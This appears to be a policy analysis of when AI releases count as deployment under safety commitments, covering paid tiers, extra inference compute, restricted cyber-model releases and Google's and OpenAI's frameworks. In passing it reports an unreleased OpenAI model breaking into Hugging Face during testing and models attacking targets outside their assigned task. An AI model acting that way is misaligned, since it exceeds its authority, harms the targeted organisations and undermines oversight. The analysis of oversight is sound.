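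Price also does little to keep out the people safety tests are meant to guard against. It deters the curious, but someone planning a serious attack could subscribe for one month and cancel. Google's main concern about biological weapons was an attacker with few resources, yet it still judged that a subscription costing $249.99 a month needed extra safeguards.

Usage limits are a better argument. Google expected that someone would need many interactions to make progress towards a weapon, each of which gave it another chance to detect the attempt through monitoring. It also listed its usage limits among the things that made harmful information harder to extract. A product that allows a few prompts a day is therefore safer than one that allows thousands.

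Still, the usage limits are a safeguard on a release, and the company can loosen them at any time. OpenAI raised the monthly allowance for Pro users of deep research from 100 queries to 120 on the day it published the system card, and to 250 in April. If the original limit of 100 kept the launch from counting as public deployment, it would be hard to say how high the limit had to be for it to count.

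OpenAI instead justified the Pro launch as part of "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing systems in stages and learning from each one. There is a good case for this, because a fault that appears while only Pro subscribers have the tool harms fewer people than one that appears after everyone has it. If even the smallest release triggered every duty, a company might skip it and go straight to a large one.

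I don't find that last worry persuasive for model cards. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in stages and Google limited Deep Think to one subscription, but both releases had a card on the first day. OpenAI had also finished its main tests of deep research before the Pro launch. It could have published those results on 2 February and added the later ones on 25 February.

### The same model with more computing time

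A more technical defence is that the "Pro" or "Heavy" version subscribers buy is an existing model on a higher setting, so the existing model's safety report covers it. A company can improve a model's answers without changing its weights, by letting it reason for longer or by running it several times in parallel and combining the results.

OpenAI has relied on this reasoning for its Pro variants, inferring their safety from tests of the base model. When it launched o3-pro in June 2025, it referred users to the system card for o3 because the underlying model was the same. In the GPT-5 system card that August, it described the Pro version as its GPT-5 reasoning model with parallel computing. It considered the results for the ordinary version "strong proxies" and did not repeat the safety evaluations in the parallel setting. This was less risky for GPT-5 than it sounds, because OpenAI was already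 treating the base model as highly capable in biology and had added safeguards for that.

The defence wouldn't have worked for deep research. That tool ran on an early version of o3, which OpenAI had not yet released, so there was no earlier card to refer to. OpenAI had also given the model new training in how to browse.

Where the weights really are the same, the inference is sound only if extra computing time does little for dangerous capabilities. It can clearly do a lot for general ones. On ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1% and its Deep Think preview 45.1%, at 100 times the cost, according to *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*. (Google's figure for Deep Think allowed the model to run code, so longer reasoning may not explain the whole gain.)

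*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found that using more computing to run a model brings diminishing returns and that performance eventually levels off. By its estimate, a developer that trains a model with a tenth of the computing needs roughly 25 times more when the model runs to reach the same performance. So a weak model doesn't become a frontier model just because someone pays to run it longer. But MIRI also found that larger models gain more from each extra unit of reasoning on long, hard tasks. The models in companies' top subscriptions therefore stand to gain the most.

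Published tests of dangerous capabilities give mixed evidence. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did better than the version of 2.5 Pro that Google tested in the spring of 2025. It solved all 13 of the medium hacking contests in Google's older set, where 2.5 Pro had solved 10, and it triggered the new alert for weapons. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of computing time, because Google had also trained Deep Think with new methods and given it a collection of worked mathematical solutions, and either change could explain the better results.

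Gemini 3.1 Pro gives a cleaner comparison, because Google DeepMind tested its hacking skills with and without Deep Think. After accounting for the cost of the extra computing, Google found that the model did considerably worse with Deep Think. Even when the model used a great deal of computing, the results did not suggest that Deep Think made it more capable. This is evidence for OpenAI's assumption.

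It covers only cyberattacks, though. For biological and other weapons, manipulation, AI research and misalignment, Google reports results only for Deep Think mode, so a reader can't tell what the mode added. The weapons result for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think is a reason not to assume that the mode never adds anything. OpenAI cautioned in the deep research card that its evaluations gave a lower bound on what the model could do, and that longer runs might reveal more capability.

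Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought that critics of the February upgrade had missed the real problem. His comments, which Mowshowitz quotes, came before it was clear that Deep Think was running on a new model. Brown argued that a model's capability depends on how much computing a user gives it. Anyone willing to write the software and pay the bill could already run existing models for longer than Deep Think runs, and so get better results. Most safety frameworks date from around 2023, before the amount of computing a user chose mattered much. He suggested testing each model on the assumption that a user might spend, say, $1,000 on a task. If companies did that, he thought releasing Deep Think would probably make no meaningful difference to safety. In a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown proposes reporting performance as a curve against computing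 instead of a single score.

Mowshowitz answered that if Google's method of running the model was no better than what outsiders could build, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro that way before its first release, and if the method was better, it needed its own tests. He added that convenience matters, because much of the difficulty is in working out how to spend $1,000 of computing usefully on one question. A subscription removes that obstacle for everyone who buys it, including people who couldn't have built the software themselves.

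Despite their differences, both positions imply that a company should test a model at the highest setting it intends to sell, and preferably higher. One report can then cover both the free version and the expensive one. Google more or less did this with Gemini 3.1 Pro by concentrating its evaluation on Deep Think mode, but its mistake was to publish the results after subscribers already had the upgrade. OpenAI did not do this for GPT-5 Pro, so his own company's card fell short of Brown's standard.

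### "Not a frontier model"

OpenAI used a different defence for GPT-4.1, which it released to developers through its API in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, so it would not get a separate card. That defence does not depend on who could use the model or whether they had to pay.

The argument that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model is a stronger defence than the paywall, because the White House and Seoul promises both depend on how a model compares with the frontier. GPT-4.1 improved on OpenAI's earlier general model, GPT-4o, especially at programming, but OpenAI already had stronger reasoning models. The Hiroshima code has no such condition, so it is less helpful to OpenAI.

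The weakness is that the company decides which models are at the frontier. A model can be worse than its rivals on average but better at one dangerous skill, and nobody outside the company can tell without published results. The company could have settled the matter with little work by publishing a page of test scores showing that GPT-4.1 was no more dangerous than a model with a full system card.

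Companies can rarely use this defence for their top subscription tiers, because they put their strongest models there and advertise them as such. OpenAI announced that deep research had scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, compared with 9.1% for its earlier model o1, which, unlike deep research, could not access the web. Google wrote that its February upgrade would "push the frontier of intelligence". If companies were also exempt from reporting on models behind a paywall, a company could sell its most capable model to subscribers, give everyone else a weaker one, and not have to publish a report on either.

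## Does a release to selected organisations count?

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each launched a leading model that they at first offered only to customers they had chosen, rather than to anyone who could pay for a subscription. Anthropic and OpenAI did this mainly because their models had become so good at breaking into computer systems that the companies did not want to give everyone the full version.

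OpenAI had begun vetting users for this kind of work in February 2026 through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. People who defend computer systems could verify their identity to get more capable models, and the most permissive tier was invitation-only. In April OpenAI expanded the pilot to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*, and gave the top tier a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Anthropic went further that month by holding back its best general-purpose model.

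### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and its decision not to sell the model to the general public. In tests, the model had found and exploited "zero-day" flaws (ones the software's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and browsers without human help.

Only members of a programme for defending important software got access to the model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Members could use the model through ordinary cloud services for $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output (a token is a word or part of one). Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits to cover the cost. Its terms allowed partners to use the model only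 for cybersecurity.

According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model is dated the same day and is 244 pages long. Anthropic had never before published a card for a model it was not putting on general sale. It said that its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had not required it to hold the model back. Unless otherwise noted, the card's results are for the final version of the model with its safeguards on. Outside groups, including government organisations, also tested the model.

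Anthropic's wording doesn't settle whether giving selected partners access to Mythos Preview was a release. The company decided against releasing the model "for general availability" but "decided to release the model to a small number of partners". *Anthropic Restricts Claude Mythos AI Access Through Project Glasswing for Security Research* quotes a post in which Willison wrote that Anthropic "didn't release" it. The newsletter writer kenhuangus also says the model has a card but no release, then quotes Anthropic calling it the most cyber-capable model "we have released".

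Under the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy then in force, Anthropic had to publish a discussion of the risks when it "publicly" deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report. It published one on 7 April. Anthropic said that many partners had by then been using Mythos for several weeks. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argues that the discussion was probably late. The policy doesn't define public deployment, and the post finds no principled definition that includes the 40 organisations but excludes the launch partners who came before them.

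This argument assumes that Anthropic regarded the April announcement as a public deployment. The system card partly supports this, because Anthropic cites the rule there, replaces "publicly deploy" with "release", and applies the rule to Mythos Preview. Anthropic could say that it published the discussion voluntarily. But then the rule would not have covered the most capable model the company had ever offered to customers, which would be worse for the policy than a report that came a few weeks late.

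During those weeks, the launch partners were using the model to examine their own software. That is practical work, so the model was already deployed in the ordinary sense of the word. Anthropic also called the partners "external customers" in its risk update. Both facts count against another possible defence, that the partners were only testing the model.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

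Two months later, on 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched a model of this class, Claude Fable 5, for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for organisations that already had Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5 had safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive areas of biology. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards for Mythos 5, which it offered to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers in collaboration with the US government.

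*Behold Mythos!* lists the same features for both models, except that only Fable 5 has safety classifiers, separate programs that screen for dangerous requests. Anthropic updated both in September. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards.

Whether two versions of the same model count as one deployment or two depends on what the required tests are meant to measure. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what the underlying model can do without safeguards, so one set of results can cover both versions. A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get dangerous help from a particular version, so its results apply only to that version. Even if Fable 5's classifiers block nearly every attack, for example, Mythos 5 could still be easy to misuse.

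Anthropic covered both versions in one document, *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This finding is useful to customers of either version because safeguards can fail. But it doesn't describe what a typical Fable 5 user can get from the model, or exactly what a Mythos 5 customer can get, since Anthropic lifted only some of the safeguards for Mythos 5 customers.

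It is better to treat the two versions as two deployments of one model, with shared capability results and separate safeguard tests. If they counted as one deployment, a company could test the well-guarded version and treat the other as covered. It could also publish a report when it releases the model to a few dozen partners, then open the model to millions of people without testing whether the new safeguards work. Two deployments don't have to mean two long reports. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists its October 2026 document on GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the system card for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra.

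The line between model and product is sometimes less clear. According to mythos.one, Fable 5.1 declines some high-risk requests and passes others to Anthropic's Opus models, so tests of Fable 5.1 alone would not fully describe the product. A product can also keep its name while the model behind it changes. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* documentation, written for vetted security customers, lists "daybreak-red-latest" as an alias for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI can point the alias at a newer model, and customers who use the alias would then get that model without choosing it. A duty that applied only when a company launched a new product would not cover such a change.

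### GPT-6 Astra, from selected customers to paid plans

OpenAI combined restricted and general release in a single launch. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in its next model. Critical is the top level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and a model that reaches it needs safeguards even during development. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer running it.

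By then OpenAI was managing access for security professionals through a two-tier programme called Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general model without some of the outer filters that ordinary users face. Daybreak Red gives them models that OpenAI has specially trained for work such as simulated attacks. SecurityBrief UK lists identity verification, account security measures, monitoring and limits on approved uses among the controls.

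On 3 September OpenAI began offering Astra to a limited set of organisations. In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it promised access "over the coming days" for developers and people on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans. A week later Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) referred to a version "being broadly released". OpenAI reserved the most advanced cyber work for a small group of "alpha testers", and Daybreak Blue customers were to follow.

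The general version had several new safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applied stricter rules to accounts it considered risky and added monitoring that could stop a task if the model appeared to be exceeding its authority.

The table shows when each of the three sets of promises would first apply to Astra, on the plainest reading of the words.

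| Step in the rollout | Testing | Reporting |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own staff use Astra | Seoul, but only if internal use is deployment | No promise that depends on a release |
| Selected organisations get access from 3 September | Seoul and Hiroshima | Hiroshima, which covers "releases" whether or not they are public |
| Subscribers and developers get access | White House | White House, because anyone who pays can use the model |
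| Daybreak Blue customers get advanced cyber access | All three again, if new safeguards make a new deployment | Hiroshima again, on the same condition |

The White House text is hard to apply to the last step, because only approved customers can use Daybreak Blue. The text's promise to test "major public releases" would cover Daybreak Blue only if it and the general launch counted as one release.

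The choice of reading made little difference for Astra. OpenAI announced the Critical rating two days before the first organisations got access, so it had made its main cyber assessment before the launch. It also promised to publish the system card at launch, and its safety overview of Astra refers readers to the card. A card published on 3 September would have met the reporting duty at every external step.

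It is less clear which version of Astra the published results describe. OpenAI's scores for writing exploits (working attacks on a flaw) in its newer browser benchmark reflect Daybreak Blue access, "not the default production configuration". OpenAI also tested whether models would attack tempting targets outside their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra in none, but both ran without their usual cyber safeguards. OpenAI stated these conditions, and removing safeguards is the right way to measure capability and alignment. But neither result shows how well the safeguards work in the version that subscribers use.

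### GPT-6 Cyber and Gemini 4 Argon

On 5 November OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a model that most people may never be able to use. It is a version of Astra that OpenAI trained further to find flaws, test whether attackers could exploit them and help fix them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI restricted access because malicious users could use the model to make cyberattacks much more powerful.

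OpenAI first released GPT-6 Cyber only to selected customers in Daybreak Red, a tier whose members it had already vetted. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reported that the rest of the tier would get access over the following weeks. Until then, they could use the older GPT-5.6 Cyber.

OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Cyber for actions outside the customer's authorisation and blocks some high-risk requests. For high-risk tools, it accepts connections only from approved internet addresses, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, links to a separate system card. A separate card makes sense because additional training made GPT-6 Cyber a different model from Astra, whereas Daybreak Blue is Astra with different filters. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Cyber outperformed Astra on most cyber tasks, including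 those that Astra did not refuse.

The Indian Express wrote that OpenAI "released" GPT-6 Cyber, while OpenAI used the word "introducing" in its announcement. Either way, OpenAI made the model available to outsiders for practical work, which is deployment under the Seoul commitments and a release under the Hiroshima code. It is probably not a "public release" under the White House text, since nobody can get access merely by asking or paying.

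That gap in the White House text would have lasted only days for Astra, but it could be permanent for GPT-6 Cyber, and it was permanent for Mythos Preview if Anthropic kept to its plan. WaveSpeed quotes Anthropic's statement that it did "not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available". On a strict reading, the White House promises never required a report on GPT-6 Cyber or Mythos Preview, even though OpenAI and Anthropic restricted them because they were dangerous. Both companies published system cards anyway.

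For example, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, and 9to5Google reported that Google restricted access at first. The model card may have appeared up to 13 days after the announcement. If the card was late, Google was slow to meet the Hiroshima duty to report to its first customers, but the White House duty did not yet apply.

### Time for defenders

The main argument for restricted release is that it lets defenders find and fix flaws before attackers can use the same model. Mowshowitz made this case in *Claude Mythos*, writing that if anyone with a credit card could use Mythos, attackers would get exploits for essentially all the software on Earth. He compared the decision to restrict Mythos with OpenAI's initial refusal to release GPT-2, an early language model that turned out to be harmless. He thought OpenAI's caution was reasonable at the time, but that the danger from Mythos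 was much more specific.

OpenAI makes a similar argument in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). It expects attackers to use AI at unprecedented speed and scale, so it wants "trusted defenders everywhere" to have the best models first.

Early results suggest that a head start is useful. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated as high severity, and Mozilla has released fixes for many of them. Brian Grinstead, a Firefox engineer, said in a comment published by Help Net Security that the model found them after several earlier frontier models had helped to harden the code. The researchers also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. The Linux search cost $1.2 million, according to a TechCrunch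 report cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). A hostile government could easily afford that if the model were on general sale.

But the head start is short. Anthropic launched Fable 5 for everyone two months after Mythos Preview, although with more safeguards, and a competitor or an open-weight developer could end the head start sooner. A fix also helps only the people who install it.

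Restricted release also makes misuse easier to monitor. A company can limit customers by contract, learn each customer's normal activity and trace suspicious activity to a named organisation. One of the five pillars of OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan is "preserving visibility and control in deployment". But vetting establishes who owns an account, not who is using it. OpenAI evidently recognised this weakness when it added protections against stolen credentials for GPT-6 Cyber.

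### Who gets access, and who checks?

The company decides who gets the advantage, and it may have commercial reasons for its choice. Fortune (2026) reported at the time of the Astra announcement that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI therefore judges which customers are trustworthy and earns money from those it approves.

In an article reposted by longform.social, Amit Jaju of the consultancy Ankura argued that OpenAI built goodwill with regulators and secured "a strategic market position" by offering the European Commission access to one of its models. He noted that Anthropic had first shared Mythos only with selected American technology partners. He thought it did so because of the risks, but organisations elsewhere still had to wait for access.

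Releasing a model only to selected organisations can harm defenders outside that group. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the people responding to the attack could not use frontier models. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio welcomed Daybreak Blue as a remedy for that gap, but cautioned that guardrails on AI models never controlled a defence. Other security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Blue still leave them worse off than attackers, who can remove the guardrails from an open-weight model.

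Outsiders are also less able to check the company's claims. The forum post about Mythos Preview noted that readers had to rely on Anthropic's own evaluations because the public could not use the model. Independent researchers could at least run their own tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro after its launch. Government testers and partners provide some check on a restricted model, and Mozilla could confirm the Firefox flaws. But the company chooses these testers and partners, and confirming flaws in a browser reveals little about how the model behaves elsewhere.

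A release to selected organisations can also come with weaker safeguards. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of a set of sensitive requests, such as bypassing a login system, in its general version and 2% with Daybreak Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specially trained model in Daybreak Red, completed 95%. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* warned that reduced safeguards bring added risk. OpenAI had rated that model "High", one level below "Critical", according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Defenders need a model that will do such work, so the high figure isn't a fault in itself, but limiting the number of customers gives little protection if an attacker gets into a vetted account.

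Limiting access also does less to address the risk that the model might do something destructive without being told to. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but warned that its rare misaligned actions could be very concerning because it was so capable. The forum post pointed out that the launch partners were close to the worst possible recipients of a misaligned model, since between them they run much of the internet. A few dozen such customers could expose more people to harm than a million subscribers using the model for homework. Testing for this risk should therefore be finished before the first partner connects the model to its systems, whether or not anyone calls the release public.

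## How do the companies' own safety frameworks define deployment?

The Seoul commitments left each company to decide what it means to "deploy" a model, so the meaning depends on the company's safety framework. In its framework, a company promises to have certain tests and safeguards ready by a certain point, which it has to specify. Google now defines four kinds of deployment and sets different rules for them. OpenAI doesn't define any, but attaches separate duties to external deployment, large-scale internal deployment and further development. Neither framework has an exception for models that the company calls experimental.

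### Google's line moves from general availability to the first outside user

Google has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework since May 2024. Version 2.0, from February 2025, was in force when the company launched Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experiment. It required Google to approve a safety case before the "general availability" of any model that had reached a critical capability level. A safety case is an argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Taken literally, the rule would have let Google offer such a model to the whole public under an experimental label before approving its safety case. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached no critical level, so the rule did not apply to it. Still, the wording fits Google's position in that dispute that the production launch was the release that mattered.

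Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) refers to "external deployment". In it, Google promises "a risk assessment for the first external deployment" of a new frontier model. The word "for" doesn't specify timing, so a company could finish the assessment after the launch. Google also promises to review safety cases before deployment, but it requires a safety case only for a model that has reached a critical level, and it normally uses the risk assessment to find out whether a model has.

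Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) closes this gap. Google now carries out what it calls a critical capability assessment, centred on dangerous-capability evaluations, "prior to the first external deployment" of a new frontier model. If this rule had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google would have had to run such evaluations on it before 25 March 2025. It could not have inferred the model's capabilities from its tests of Gemini 2.0, unless it treated 2.5 as a further version of the same model.

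Version 3.1 also has a glossary, which defines four kinds of deployment:

- External deployments are "model releases to entities outside of Google". They range from small private releases to general ones for "the broader public".
- Low-risk external deployments are "small scale and private releases restricted to particular external groups or organizations".
- Internal deployments are releases to Google employees for internal use.
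- High-risk internal deployments are releases to employees for uses that could "enable severe threat scenarios", such as automating AI research or building Google's internal security infrastructure.

The 60 parliamentarians who wrote to Google in August 2025 asked it to accept that a model is deployed once it is publicly accessible. Google adopted a definition less than eight months later that is broader than theirs, because it also covers a release to a single outside organisation. The definition can't be used to show that Google broke a promise in March 2025, because Google had not yet adopted it. But Google could not use the argument about experimental releases again without contradicting its own glossary.

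### Footnote 4 and small private releases

Under a footnote in its framework, Google may skip the capability assessment for a low-risk external deployment, such as one to "a small number of trusted testers". Its governance function must first decide that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached one of the framework's capability levels. This exception is sensible for a dozen testers under contract, who need access before anyone knows what the model can do.

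The footnote is less clear about the safety case. Google requires one when a model reaches a critical level, but it can't be sure whether an unassessed model has reached that level. Presumably Google would have to write the safety case as if the model had reached it.

This exception depends on who gets the model, whether or not the company calls it experimental. An experimental model that anyone can open in a browser does not qualify. The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was neither small nor private, and Google had not restricted it to particular groups. An experiment with a few hundred invited users might qualify, but so might a finished product that Google gave to the same few hundred people.

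A paid-tier release doesn't fit either. Anyone who chooses to pay can subscribe to Google's $249.99 Ultra plan, so it would be hard for Google to argue that subscribers are a "particular external group". If they were, almost any commercial product would count as private.

Restricted releases are the most likely to qualify for the exception. The first customers for Gemini 4 Argon may have been few enough, though Google gives no number for "small scale". A release to thousands of vetted security professionals would be private but not obviously small. Google also doesn't promise to disclose when it uses the exception, so outsiders can't tell whether it ever has.

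The name "low-risk" is also a problem, because the definition depends only on the size and privacy of the release, not on what customers do with the model. If Google gave a model like Claude Mythos Preview to a few companies that run much of the internet, that would count as a low-risk deployment under the glossary. The governance function could still refuse to waive the assessment, and I think it should, but only people at Google would make that decision.

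### OpenAI's High threshold

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. It has no glossary and uses the word "deployment" without defining it. OpenAI's obligations under the framework depend on how capable a model is, in which field, and what the company plans to do with it.

| Field | If the model reaches High | If the model reaches Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Security controls, plus safeguards against misuse before external deployment | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |
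| Cybersecurity | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment | The same |
| AI self-improvement | Security controls | The same |

In biology, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps people with basic training create a known biological or chemical threat. In cybersecurity, it reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Misalignment safeguards protect against a model causing harm on its own initiative, rather than through a person's misuse.

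The rules for High capability depend on "external deployment", which OpenAI does not divide into stages. A preview, a $200 subscription and a release to ten vetted customers are all external in the ordinary sense, so the safeguards have to be ready before any of them. By its own account, OpenAI followed this order with deep research.

A restricted release can still have different safeguards, because OpenAI counts the restriction itself as one. Its list of arguments that could justify a deployment includes "trust-based access", the claim that the people who get the model won't use it to cause severe harm. OpenAI has to know what the model can do before it argues that its customers are trustworthy. Google is more lenient, since it may be able to skip the capability assessment for a small private release. OpenAI's approach seems better, because it is hard to judge how far to trust a customer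 with a model whose abilities are unknown.

OpenAI's framework is fairly clear about when the company must decide whether to go ahead, but much less clear about how much protection is enough. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, objects that this phrase would describe adequate safeguards at any level of capability, so it specifies almost nothing about what this level requires. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its own leaders, recommends whether to go ahead, and the company's leadership can reject the recommendation.

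The meaning of deployment also matters when a competitor releases a model. OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI would have to confirm this rigorously, publicly acknowledge the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Google may consider whether another company's "publicly deployed" model has the same capabilities and weaker protection. A broad definition of public deployment would therefore loosen Google's duties in this respect. If Mythos Preview counted as publicly deployed even though only selected organisations had it, Google could cite it as a reason its own release added little risk.

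### Critical models and the promised rewrite

For Critical capability, OpenAI requires safeguards while it is still developing the model, "irrespective of deployment plans". A company can't avoid such a rule by calling a release limited or experimental, or by not releasing the model at all.

In April 2025 OpenAI had no model at the Critical level and had not worked out what a Critical standard would involve. It said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026 it announced a rewrite. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company thought the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. One reason was that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and another was that an unreleased model had broken into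 Hugging Face during testing.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite yet. When it confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September, it linked to its April 2025 announcement of version 2. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold* (2026), from 27 October, still uses the April 2025 version's definition of Critical. OpenAI could have published a new version since then, but it had expected to do so before Astra reached the threshold and evidently did not.

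This leaves some doubt about whether OpenAI followed its own rule. Version 2 required it to halt further development of Astra until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI paused some work on Astra in August, and its September post has a section on the safeguards that critical capabilities require. It may have set the standard in that post instead of in the framework. That would satisfy the wording, which doesn't require the standard to be in any particular document. But it would mean that OpenAI wrote the standard for its first Critical model when that model was nearly ready to launch.

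OpenAI has since released models with a Critical rating to ordinary customers. It gave GPT-6.1 Terra to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users and to developers. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, launched on 17 November, also have the rating and are available to the same groups, according to Inc. Russia. GPT-6 Cyber has the same rating but is only for selected security customers, according to Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* (2026). So the rating determines when safeguards must exist, and OpenAI decides separately who may use the model.

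### When does a new version need new tests?

Companies often update their models, so a rule about the first deployment of a new model depends on what counts as new. Under version 3.1 of Google's framework, two versions count as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. Google has to assess the first version it releases. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and Google also believes the change could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

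The second condition is new. Under version 3.0 of Google's framework, a meaningful new capability or a material increase in performance was enough, although Google did not have to repeat any step where the earlier assessment was "still appropriate". That version was in force in February 2026, when Google upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think and then argued that the framework did not strictly require anything for the upgrade. The upgrade nearly doubled the mode's score on a test of abstract puzzles, which is hard to call anything but a material increase, so Google's argument must have relied on that exception. Version 3.1, which Google published two months later, makes such an argument easier.

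Version 3.1 is stricter about such paid modes in another respect. Google tries to test each model with the tools and software that users will probably combine with it, and this version adds "inference compute", the computing a model uses while it answers, to that list. The base model's assessment should therefore give some idea of what a mode like Deep Think can do.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to "any new or updated deployment" that might plausibly reach a threshold, if no existing safeguards report addresses the associated risks. One of OpenAI's examples is a significant change in the conditions of an existing deployment, such as publishing the weights or letting customers train the model further. Under that wording, a company could need a new review for a model it has not altered. Daybreak Blue, a version of Astra with fewer filters, would be a good candidate because a report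 on the ordinary version doesn't cover it.

OpenAI also intends its tests to reflect everything an attacker could get the model to do, including by using "the highest-capability tier of system settings". This is a sensible rule for subscription tiers, but OpenAI did not clearly follow it four months later, when it relied on the ordinary version's test results for GPT-5 Pro.

Both companies have some discretion over whether their frameworks cover models that are not at the frontier. Google defines a frontier model as one whose abilities "near or exceed those of other Google models", whereas the White House and Seoul promises use the whole industry as the comparison. Google may also check weaker models for surprising gains. OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model that it plans to deploy externally, plus incremental updates and smaller models with "unexpectedly significant" increases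 in capability. Its Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. If OpenAI was right that GPT-4.1 was behind the frontier and had gained nothing unexpected, neither rule would have required the company to test it for dangerous capabilities.

### Internal use

Both frameworks count internal use as deployment, which goes further than the plain text of the Seoul commitments. But neither company applies all of its rules to internal use.

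Google's framework requires safeguards against weapons and cyberattacks only for external deployment, because Google considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with employees who might misuse a model. For risks from AI research and misalignment, Google also reviews high-risk internal deployments before they begin, if the model has reached a relevant capability level. Version 3.0 of the framework referred to "large scale" internal deployments instead of high-risk ones. The change makes sense, because a small team that uses a model to automate AI research could create more risk than 10,000 employees who use it to write emails.

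A model reaches Google's first critical level for AI research when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has sped up substantially as a result. Google can observe this only after using the model internally, so for this level the review can only precede the next high-risk use. A model reaches the second level when it could fully automate the work of a research team, and Google could in principle test for that ability before using the model internally.

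OpenAI requires misalignment safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cyber capability, but does not define "large-scale". The critique of version 2 of OpenAI's framework praises OpenAI for now considering misalignment during internal use, since the previous version had only one sentence on misalignment, but criticizes the framework because cybersecurity is the only field that clearly triggers these safeguards. For High capability in AI self-improvement, OpenAI requires only security controls, which protect the model from theft but do little about how it behaves.

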